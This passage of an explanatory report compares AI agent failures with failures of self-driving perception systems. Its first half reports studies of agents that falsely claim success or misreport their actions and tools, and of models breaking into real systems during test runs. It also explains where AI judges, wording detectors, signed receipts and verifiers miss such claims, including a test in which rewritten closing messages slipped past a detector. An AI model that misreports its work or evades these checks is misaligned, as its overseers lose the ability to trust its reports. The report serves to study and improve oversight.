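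In 10.3% of these failures, the agent misreported its own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after saying it had changed them all. In another 3.2%, the agent misstated the contents or condition of its environment, as the Replit agent did when it said no version of the database survived. In a further 3.1%, the agent misstated facts about its own tools. One agent said it could not send email although it had a connection to Gmail. These categories describe what the agent told the user, so they include deliberate misstatements as well as mistaken beliefs.

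The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents. Each user read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 kinds of failure and rated how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. Users tended to rate the more serious kinds as harder to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Misreported actions were among the failures users considered both serious and hard to notice.

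This result concerns users' expectations, since nobody measured how often they caught each failure. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than those who had only imagined it, and as easier to notice than those who only thought it plausible. Some of the correlation may arise because a failure seems more serious when it is hidden.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied logs of 20,574 programming sessions instead of users' recollections. They counted a problem only if the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and found 16,118 such episodes. The agent reported its own work inaccurately in 22.58% of them and misdiagnosed the project in 11.56%. The most common cause of a wrong diagnosis was acting too early. For example, an agent might blame cached data for a build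 failure that came from one particular file.

Lasting damage like Gupta's was rare in these sessions. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in 90.5% the only harm to the developer was extra effort or lost trust. But the developers often prevented worse damage. Of the 1,504 episodes recorded as resolved in the logs, 91.5% needed an explicit objection from the developer, and the agent corrected itself in only 3%. Agents corrected malformed commands and similar operating errors more often, in about 20% of the resolved cases. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because the command line or tool often exposes such errors immediately.

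Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of episodes. That share can grow even if inaccurate self-reports become less frequent. If, for the same number of messages, episodes fell from 100 to 60 and inaccurate self-reports from 20 to 15, the share would rise from 20% to 25%.

### Why these records give no failure rate

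A failure appears in a collection of complaints only if someone notices it and then decides to write about it. The expected number of complaints is therefore:

complaints = failures × share noticed × share of those reported

Suppose that agents make 1,000 false completion reports and get stuck in 1,000 endless loops. If users notice 10% of the false reports and 90% of the loops, and write a post for 1% of the failures they notice, there will be one post about a false report and nine about loops. Someone counting the posts might conclude that loops are nine times as frequent, even though the two failures are equally common.

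Mittal and colleagues found that how often a kind of failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many surveyed users had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.031). When asked to recall a failure, none of the 73 participants mentioned excessive flattery or apology, but 13 of the 16 users asked about it directly had experienced it. The survey also misses failures that users never discovered. The figure of 4,367 out of 163,487 is not a failure rate, because posts do not correspond one-to-one with tasks and many describe no particular task.

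Incident reports are even more selective. Gupta and Lemkin noticed their losses because a folder and a database were missing, but one wrong value that an agent saves in a spreadsheet may never be noticed or reported. The reports also don't include the number of tasks that went well, whereas analysts can compare vehicle crashes with miles driven.

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. That review missed the fourth incident, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. These totals do not give a rate, because the right denominator would be the number of runs in which a model reached real systems after being told that it could not.

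The programming logs come closest to giving a rate, because Tang and colleagues know how many sessions they searched. Their figures imply that developers challenged about 18 of the agents' self-reports per 100 sessions. But the logs come only from developers who chose to make them public, and the count omits false reports that developers believed, ignored or fixed without comment. Yang and colleagues avoided this omission by checking the reports in their random sample against the record of the agent's work.

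## Can a second check catch the error?

Comparing an agent's report with the record of its work can expose false claims that no user noticed, and a harness can do this before anyone relies on the report. How much a check catches depends mainly on the evidence it uses. Suppose an agent tells a customer that it has issued a refund. A developer could test that claim in several ways:

| Check | Evidence it uses | How a false claim could still pass |
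|---|---|---|
| AI judge | The conversation and the tool replies | The agent's closing message sounds convincing |
| Text classifier | Wording that accompanied past failures | The message reads like one from a successful run |
| Signed receipt | A protected record of the tool call | The call ran, but the payment service rejected the refund later |
| Visual critic | The screen and the proposed click | The page displays a false confirmation |
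| Direct query | The stored refund record | The query reads an old copy or the wrong record |

### How often agents claim success after failing

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared the first two checks. Most of the runs came from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program compares the final database with the correct one. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, produced 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 failed.

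Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's last message for specific phrases. Wording such as "successfully" or "has been" marked a false success, while "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human marked an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of wording, or neither, counted as ambiguous. Human reviewers agreed with 91.5% of 200 sampled false-success and honest-failure labels.

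| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

An agent's claim can be true and still be labeled a false success, as when it accurately reports cancelling the wrong booking. The share of failures with this label ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to give reasons why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

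In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. In telecom, the simulated customer can check the state independently, which may discourage or expose unfounded claims. Even if every ambiguous telecom run were a false success, the share would be only about 21%. But telecom is the only domain where the customer can check, its tasks differ in other ways, and it has just 15 false successes, so Advani treats the effect of a second observer as a hypothesis.

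Advani also studied AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. Its agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so the label does not depend on their wording. Advani used only the two agent designs that ever recorded a failure. In 1,425 (75.8%) of their 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agent had recorded "success". The models, which include GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, are old.

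### Why AI judges missed false successes

An AI judge is a second model that reads the record of a run and assesses whether the agent completed the task. Advani scored judges by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

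None of the five judge models exceeded 0.65 on tau2-bench under any prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, scoring 0.640 when Advani removed the agent's closing message and 0.576 when the message was present. It scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions, so it was not failing for lack of information about the task.

Confident wording seems to have misled the judges. Advani compared pairs of failed runs in which one agent admitted a problem and the other falsely claimed success. In roughly 70% to 82% of pairs, the judges considered the run with the admitted problem more likely to have failed.

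The judges' best AUROC on AppWorld, 0.54, is much weaker evidence against them. Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, but all 200 runs in that test were failures, half of them false successes and half honest failures. A perfect judge would answer "no" every time and have no reason to rank one group above the other, so it would score about 0.5.

### Detecting false success from wording

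Advani's simplest detectors count words and pairs of words, give more weight to the rarer ones, and learn which patterns accompany false success. On tau2-bench tasks absent from the training data, two of these detectors reached AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.85. A much larger neural network also reached 0.83.

A detector run on sequences of AppWorld tool calls scored 0.95 at separating false successes from failures the agent reported. A developer can already tell these apart by reading the status the agent recorded. The tau2-bench result is more useful because it measures how well a detector separates real successes from false ones.

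About 7% of the real and false successes on tau2-bench were false. In 1,000 such runs, a reviewer who checked the 100 that the detector ranked most suspicious would find about 50 of the 70 false successes, along with 50 false alarms. Advani reports that at this 10% review rate, the detector catches 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. The published precision figures imply that nearly half of the judge's test cases were false successes, so even a perfect judge could have caught only about 21% of them by flagging 10% of the cases. Adjusting for this raises the judge's share to roughly 15%, still far below the detector's.

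The detectors performed better on a new model than in a new domain. When Advani held out one model at a time, the average AUROC was about 0.9, although the training data included other models' attempts at the same tasks. Training on airline tasks and testing on retail ones, or the reverse, gave an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest detector's score to between 0.79 and 0.83. A detector trained on runs from 2024 scored 0.73 on newer runs.

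Training an agent against a wording detector would probably make the detector less effective, because the agent could change its phrasing without doing more of the task. Advani tried a small version of this by having GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures so that they confidently claimed success. All 50 rewritten messages were therefore false, but the detector gave only 10 of them a false-success score above 0.5 and missed the other 40 at that threshold. Advani counts the 10 as cases where the rewrite changed the verdict, but the detector was right to score them highly.

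### Judges that also see the screen

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 vision-language models as judges of computer-use agents. The test set contained 1,019 agent runs on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judges saw the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions.

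Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge, at 89.7%. Its accuracy fell to 69.7% on 284 harder runs, chosen mostly because the annotators had disagreed about them, and the average judge scored 52% on those runs. About 70% of the harder runs were failures, so a judge that rejected every run would have scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.8. These scores aren't directly comparable with Advani's much lower ones, because *OSReward* includes failures that agents admitted or made obvious, and its judges are newer.

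Judges again accepted failed runs more often than they rejected successful ones, about three times as often overall and twice as often among the strongest models. They also relied heavily on the agent's own account. When Sun and colleagues removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points on average and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Swapping some of the screenshots for others changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point and altered 5% to 7% of verdicts, about as many as rerunning the same judge with some randomness.

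The text is evidently useful, since accuracy falls without it. But a judge that relies on an agent's description of the screen can inherit the agent's misreading, which may be why failures of perception were among the hardest to catch. Giving the judge the last sixteen screenshots instead of only the last one did not help much either. However, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that verifiers limited to the last screenshot or a fixed few do worse on long runs. The findings are compatible because a run can last 100 steps, and the decisive screen may appear well before the last sixteen.

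Adding more judges helped little because they tended to be wrong about the same runs. A majority vote of the top three beat the best single judge by about one point. On 99% of runs, at least one judge in the pool was right, but voting does not identify which one.

Sun and colleagues trained a small open model, with 9 billion parameters, on nearly 100,000 examples of judgments, which made it a stricter judge. The share of hard failures it caught rose from 14.1% to 57.6%, but the share of hard successes it recognised fell from 97.7% to 66.3%. Judging the whole benchmark cost $1.36 with this model and about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8.

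### What a signed receipt can prove

A signed receipt is a record of a tool call that the model cannot forge. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system in which the model requests a call and the harness runs it. The harness computes a hash of the input and another of the output. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The harness then signs these details with a key that the model never sees:

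signature = HMAC(secret key, receipt ID | tool name | input hash | output hash | time)

HMAC is a standard function whose output is practically impossible to produce without the key. The receipt also stores details such as the number of results and the names of senders. A checking program can flag an agent that reports five emails when the receipt records three, and it can reject a claim that cites a nonexistent receipt. The receipt does not rely on the model to report its own lookup accurately, as a status line written by the model does.

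In the published format, the signature does not directly cover the number of results or the extracted details. A careful checker would recompute them from the raw output, which it can check against the signed hash.

Basu tested the system on 1,200 responses with planted errors and 600 without. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 87.6% of wrong counts, and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean responses. The reported overall detection rate is 91%, but the six types of error were equally common and their detection rates average about 87%. Errors in real use may be subtler than planted ones.

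A valid receipt proves that the harness ran a particular call and received a particular output, but not that the output was true or that the agent understood it. If an agent looks up the wrong bank account, the receipt is still valid, although a checker that knows the right account number could notice the mismatch in the input. A forged success reply like those in BreakingWeb would also get a valid receipt. Basu acknowledges that the system can miss misleading paraphrases and does not check the agent's reasoning.

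An agent can also attach a genuine receipt to the wrong claim, such as citing Monday's balance lookup as evidence for Tuesday's balance. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by tying each claim to an exact passage in its source, the version of that source, and the ordered steps that led to the claim. A person or model still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim.

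The value of a receipt also depends on who signs it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), two of four AI vendors sign their models' tool calls. Those signatures identify the model, the tool and the arguments, so they are evidence of what the model requested. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes receipts from the service that receives the request. A bank's receipt would be better evidence that the instruction arrived than the agent harness's own log, but someone would still have to check the account later to learn whether the payment went through.

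### A critic that looks before the click

Judges and receipts usually find an error after the action. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic that checks each action before the agent takes it. The harness draws a red cross on the screenshot at the agent's proposed click point. The critic identifies what is under the cross, predicts what the click will do and compares that with the task. If the critic rejects the action, it explains the problem so that the agent can revise it.

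In one case, an agent described its action as opening a "Sales" menu but gave the coordinates of the neighbouring "Catalog" icon. An older critic relied on the description and approved the click, while the new one detected that the cross marking the click was on the wrong icon. The new critic also compares the screen before and after each action and keeps a short record of what the agent has achieved.

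With this critic, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate on web tasks rose from 30.5% to 45.5%. The critic's record of what earlier actions had done helped more than its check before each click. The record alone raised the success rate to 42.9%, while the check alone raised it to 35.1%.

On a separate test with human labels for individual actions, the critic wrongly rejected only 1.9% of good actions. That figure, its overall accuracy of 59.3% and the other published scores imply that it caught only about 18% of bad actions, so its approval is weak evidence that an action is right.

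In the timing test, with Qwen3-VL-32B as the agent, the critic increased the average time per step from 8.2 to 17.4 seconds. This adds about three minutes to a task with 20 actions. Some of the delay falls between the screenshot and the click, so on a page that changes quickly, the critic could approve a click on a target that has already moved.

### Querying the environment directly

Advani's judges read the agent's messages and its tools' output, but a verifier can also inspect the result. *Veritas* (2026) is a system that writes verifiers automatically. On tau2-bench, it gives them the messages and copies of the database from before and after the run. By comparing the two copies, a verifier can detect both a missing refund and an unwanted change to another order.

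Direct access helps only if the verifier looks in the right place. Google's *VeriCUA* explores an application before choosing how to check it, because a script written without this step may query the wrong location. It also distinguishes between kinds of evidence. An edit visible on the screen may not have been saved, so the verifier can read the file to check. The agent's completion message can suggest where to look but cannot confirm that a requirement has been met.

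| Environment | False acceptances: screenshot judge | False acceptances: generated script | False acceptances: *VeriCUA* | Share of runs *VeriCUA* decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

The first three columns of figures give the share of failed runs that each method accepted as successful. *VeriCUA* also rejected about 80% of the agents' false completion reports. Part of its advantage comes from abstaining when the evidence is inconclusive. Abstentions count as rejections here, so they lower the false acceptance rate but can also discard successful runs. On OSWorld, *VeriCUA* accepted 71.3% of successful runs, compared with 78.1% for the generated script.

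An unrelated system with the same name, *VeriCUA* from Southwest Jiaotong University and others, uses a judge that can send a second model to inspect the live software. The judge agreed with OSWorld's official result on 74.1% of runs when it used only the recorded evidence, and on 82.0% when it could request up to two inspections. Most of the gain came from the first inspection.

Checking took much less effort when the judge knew where to look. To verify that an agent had disabled a presentation setting called Presenter Console, the trained judge named both the setting and its menu, and the second model found it in two steps. When a different judge named only the setting, the second model took nine steps and never found it. For a task that required notes on every slide, the trained judge looked for one slide without notes, since that was enough to establish failure.

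### What a read-back costs and when it fails

An agent can read back the result of its own action to get the same kind of evidence while it is still working. Each check requires extra calls, so an agent that checks every keystroke may spend more time checking than working, but one that checks only at the end may discover too late that it sent money to the wrong person. A sensible compromise is to verify the target before an irreversible action and read back the stored result afterwards. A static code checker can help developers find places where a read-back is missing.

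Reading data back too soon after an action, like capturing a screenshot too soon, can lead an agent to repeat an action that worked. It is safer to wait, query again, and retry the action only if the service can recognise a duplicate. Google's *VeriCUA* requires two separate pieces of contrary evidence to reject a requirement, but only one reading of stored data to confirm it. This protects against a single misdirected query, though two queries made too early could still return the same wrong answer.

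A check can also change what it is meant to observe. Google's *VeriCUA* reads the clipboard last because reading it disturbs the screen. It permits only approved read operations and compares the stored data before and after a check. Checking through the graphical interface is harder to do without side effects, since opening an email to confirm that it arrived may mark it as read.

The most serious weakness of a second check is that the same fault can affect both the action and the check. Lee and colleagues describe an agent that tried to delete an alarm but only hid its detailed view. Their critic compared the screens before and after, mistook the hidden view for a deletion, and recorded that the agent had succeeded. The alarm was still on the screen, but the agent was given this incorrect record for its next decision.

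Suppose two checks each miss 20% of failures. If their errors are independent, 4% of failures get past both. But if half of each check's misses come from a fault they share, such as the same outdated page, at least 10% get past both. After the failed deletion, the agent could have gotten evidence that did not depend on how the critic interpreted the hidden view by reopening the list of alarms or querying the clock app's stored data.

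## How do driving perception systems fail?

An automated vehicle has to work out what is on the road from sensor data and act within a second or two. It has no stored record it can query to confirm that the road ahead is clear. After a crash, though, investigators can often recover what the vehicle detected, what it predicted and when it braked, so they can trace an error to a particular stage more precisely than most studies of software agents can.

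### From sensors to steering

Many automated vehicles combine several kinds of sensor because each has different weaknesses. A camera records colour and shape, so it can be used to read traffic lights, but it does not measure distance directly and works poorly in darkness or glare. Radar uses radio echoes to measure an object's distance and speed. It works in fog but provides little information about an object's shape. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces a detailed three-dimensional picture. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had one lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras.

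The software then turns these measurements into a decision. Suppose a cyclist is crossing the road ahead. Detection finds that something occupies a patch of road, and classification labels it as a cyclist. The software estimates the cyclist's position and speed, and tracking links the detections from one moment to the next as one moving object. Prediction estimates where the cyclist will be over the next few seconds. Planning decides whether the car should brake, steer or carry on.

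Tracking matters because a single detection often shows where an object is but not where it is going. In the simplest case, the software predicts an object's position after a time *t* like this:

predicted position = current position + velocity × *t*

If the cyclist is 6 metres to the left of the car's path and approaching it at 1.5 metres per second, the software should predict that the cyclist will reach the path in four seconds. If the software loses the earlier detections and sets the velocity to zero, it will predict that the cyclist stays 6 metres away, and the car will have no reason to slow down.

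| Error | What goes wrong | Likely effect on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | The software does not detect something that is there | The car neither brakes nor steers away |
| Phantom object | It detects an obstacle that is not there | The car brakes or swerves for no reason, and the car behind may hit it |
| Misclassification | It gives an object the wrong label | The car expects the wrong behaviour and may brake too late |
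| Lost track | It stops following an object, or treats it as a new one | The car may act as if the object had stopped or disappeared |
| Wrong prediction | It detects an object but misjudges where it will go | The car yields too late, or yields when it has no need to |

A car can also have an accurate picture and respond to it badly, which is a planning error.

Tuning a system to miss fewer objects tends to make it detect more objects that aren't there. A car that brakes on weak evidence will miss fewer hazards but will also brake for more shadows and road signs. In both fatal crashes described next, the developers had designed the software to avoid needless braking.

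### A trailer that the car did not detect

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a truck's trailer as the truck crossed a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was using Autopilot, which controlled its speed and steering but required the driver to watch the road. The driver had set the speed to 74 mph. The car gave no warning and did not brake, and the National Transportation Safety Board found no record that the car's software had identified the truck as a moving hazard or a stationary object. Earlier in the trip, the software had detected vehicles ahead seven times.

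*ODI Resume* (2017), a report by the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains why a crossing trailer was so difficult for this design. The car braked automatically only if its camera and radar agreed. The camera system classified vehicles using a large collection of images of their backs, so it would not have counted the side of a trailer as a target. The radar was designed to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car, but the truck was crossing the car's path.

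The fault was therefore in perception, and it came from a limit of the design rather than a malfunction. NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers about their emergency braking systems, and none said its systems could brake for crossing vehicles. In track tests, a Mercedes also failed to respond effectively to a crossing target. NHTSA found no defect, which means the braking system worked as designed. According to ISHN, a safety trade publication, the NTSB found that the system was not designed to identify the crossing truck and could not have done so.

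Investigators recovered no images of the crash from the car's camera. NHTSA estimated that the driver could have seen the crossing trailer for at least seven seconds, or about 230 metres at the car's speed. During the 37 minutes that Autopilot was active, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds in total.

### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, the Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, when it was travelling at 44 mph. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had labelled her and where it had expected her to go:

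| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between staying still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
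| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

Uber's software discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's label changed. With no history to show that Herzberg was moving, the software usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software combined that history with a typical goal for that type of object. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to travel along the lane, so the software predicted that Herzberg would do the same, although she was walking across it.

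Keeping the history might not have been enough by itself. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had some history and still predicted that Herzberg would follow the lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it had continuously labelled the person as a pedestrian, and it never gave her that label.

A correct prediction would have left enough room to stop. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was roughly 47 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but it needed 1.4 seconds to reach that rate. The car would have travelled about 26 metres during the build-up and another 16 at full braking, or 42 metres in total. By the time the software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained.

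Planning rules then delayed the response further. When avoiding a collision required harder braking than the software's limits allowed, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the human operator to take over. Uber added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. If the collision was still unavoidable after that second, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. The operator was looking down, with a television programme playing on her phone, until about a second before impact.

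Perception, prediction and planning were therefore all at fault. Perception produced the unstable labels, but the prediction rules made them dangerous, because the car had been detecting an object for more than five seconds. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

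Uber's system had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had built into it. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 of the simulations and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

### A collision that the car misjudged

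On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped briefly, then drove on with her trapped underneath. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

The car's perception worked well at first. It classified the woman as a pedestrian 38 seconds before hitting her, and it tracked her as she crossed its lane and entered the Nissan's. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the software checked only whether either would enter the car's path, so it did not predict that the Nissan might hit her.

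The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Within a second of the Nissan's impact, the Cruise car was tracking her only intermittently, and it last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before hitting her. It sent a braking command almost immediately after that label, because it had detected something in the road ahead, and it hit her at 18.6 mph.

The car's response to the collision depended on where the impact had occurred, which the software inferred from the objects it had tracked just beforehand. By then the woman was so close to the car that its lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was supposed to pull over in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but the lane's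 edge was mislabelled on its map, so the software did not treat its position as a suitable place to stop. The car set off again 0.05 seconds after stopping and dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. The car finally stopped because one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault.

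In Tempe, the changing labels contributed to the crash. In San Francisco, Exponent concluded that the intermittent label did not contribute to the dragging, because the software treated a collision with any non-vehicle as a collision with a person. The dragging happened because the software misjudged the woman's position, so the main fault was in perception, though the mistake in the map also contributed.

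Planning was also partly at fault. Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car had enough information to determine that it had probably hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her, and that it should not have moved again without a remote operator's approval. The argument is strong because this rule would have worked even if the car could not locate her. Exponent agrees that an attentive human driver would have stopped to investigate.

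It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her in the first place. Exponent concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. But Exponent also calculates that the car could have avoided contact by sending a braking command at least 0.78 seconds before impact. That deadline came 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her, so software designed to brake when a pedestrian is struck in the next lane would have had time to act. Koopman notes that the car had sped up by 8 mph while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived. That prediction was correct, but he argues that California law required the car to slow down.

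Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of the driving software and describes an update that would have kept the car stationary after the crash. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles. If such collisions occur at random, the chance of at least one in 5 million miles is 39% at a rate of one per 10 million miles (1 − *e*<sup>−0.5</sup>) and 5% at one per 100 million (1 − *e*<sup>−0.05</sup>). The crash is more consistent with the higher rate, but one event is too little evidence to establish the rate.

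### Vehicles that do not move as expected

Some prediction errors happen even when the object is in clear view. In Cruise's account of an earlier recall, one of its cars braked too late and hit the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible connection, at about 10 mph. The bus had pulled out from a stop and then stopped in the lane. Cruise considered the bus's behaviour reasonable and predictable, and traced the crash to an error in predicting how articulated vehicles move.

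Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had a similar problem with a towed pickup truck. Shepardson (2024), in *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error*, reports that a Waymo car in Phoenix hit the truck in December 2023, one of two minor collisions in quick succession. The pickup was facing backwards and at an angle to the vehicle towing it. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, the software could mispredict the motion of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle and did not follow directly behind the towing vehicle.

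The direction a vehicle faces is usually a good guide to where it will go, but not when another vehicle is towing it. Suppose a towed truck is moving straight ahead at 10 metres per second with its body angled 10 degrees from its direction of travel. If the software predicts that the truck will move in the direction it faces, the predicted path will drift sideways at 10 × sin 10°, or about 1.7 metres per second. After two seconds, the predicted position will be about 3.5 metres to one side of the real one, roughly the width of a lane. The car may then steer into space that was wrongly predicted to be empty.

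Waymo's recall report attributes the defect to prediction, so detecting the pickup's position more accurately might not have prevented the collisions. The company had updated the software in all 444 vehicles before it announced the recall.

### Investigations and recalls up to late 2026

Later cases involve poor visibility, barriers and school buses. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies mainly on cameras. The investigation followed four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Perception is the most likely source of the problem, since these conditions hide objects from a camera. But planning matters too, because a car that detects poor visibility can slow down or hand control back to the driver.

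In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles after low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. A hanging chain is thin and reflects little laser light, so the software may fail to detect it. The software could also detect the chain but wrongly treat it as passable. The car would hit the chain in both cases, so the collision alone is not enough to determine whether the error was in perception or planning.

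Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is reviewing whether a Waymo software update fixed a defect that could cause vehicles to pass these buses, possibly after first slowing down or stopping.

The cars probably detected the bus, since they responded to something before they passed it. The software may have lost track of the bus's signals or misread them, which would be a perception error. Or it may have recognised the signals but applied the wrong rule about when to proceed, which would be a planning error. NHTSA's review is supposed to determine the cause.

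According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo completed the update on 17 November 2025, and most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after that date. These later incidents suggest that the update did not fully solve the problem. They do not show that it made the cars worse, because the number of incidents also depends on how many cars were on the road, how often they met school buses and how carefully people were watching for violations. The total number of incidents is not public, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

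### How an average score can hide a dangerous miss

Developers also measure perception on recorded drives by comparing a detector's output with objects that people have labelled by hand. One widely used dataset, nuScenes, contains 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. Its detection test covers ten classes of object, including cars, pedestrians, bicycles and traffic cones.

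A detector that accepts weaker evidence usually finds more of the real objects, which raises its recall, but also reports more false ones, which lowers its precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off in one score for each class. In nuScenes, a detection counts as a match if its centre is close enough to the object's true centre, measured along the ground. The test uses four distance limits, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, and averages the results over the limits and the ten classes to give the mean average precision (mAP).

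The overall nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines mAP with the average errors in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes, such as whether a car is parked or moving:

NDS = [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))] / 10

The sum covers the five kinds of error. A detector with an mAP of 0.70 and errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15 scores (3.5 + 3.75) / 10, or 0.725, where 3.5 is five times the mAP and 3.75 is the sum of one minus each error.

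Detectors with the same recall can pose very different risks. Suppose a test contains 300 pedestrians, each visible in 40 frames, for a total of 12,000 appearances. Two detectors each miss 120 appearances, so both have a recall of 99%. One misses 120 pedestrians for a single frame each, and tracking can easily bridge these gaps. The other misses three pedestrians in all 40 of their frames, and a car using it might hit one of them.

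The score also gives equal weight to a pedestrian in front of the car and one safely on the far pavement. It ignores pedestrians more than 40 metres away, a distance that a car travelling at 45 mph covers in two seconds. The Uber car would have needed about 42 metres to stop, so this test would not have measured whether it could detect Herzberg early enough. The test also excludes objects that returned no lidar or radar signals, although a person the sensors cannot reach may be in the greatest danger. Nor does it cover objects outside its ten classes, such as a chain across a driveway.

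Small errors in position can matter more than their effect on the score. In the San Francisco crash, the software placed the pedestrian beside the car when she was in front of it. An error of one or two metres can make that difference, but the detection would still count as a match under the looser distance limits, and the average position error would barely change if the other detections were accurate.

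Detection scores also do not measure what the rest of the software does with each object. They would not show that Uber's software discarded tracking histories or that Waymo's mispredicted the path of a towed truck. Tracking and prediction have separate tests, but these also usually report averages.

Another approach is to run the planning software twice, once with the detected objects and once with the true ones, and measure how much the planned path changes. A missed pedestrian in the car's path would then count far more than a missed parked car on a side street. But the result depends on the planning software. If it does not account for people crossing away from crosswalks, it may plan the same path whether or not the detector detects them, and the test will score a dangerous miss as harmless.

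## How far do agent errors resemble driving perception errors?

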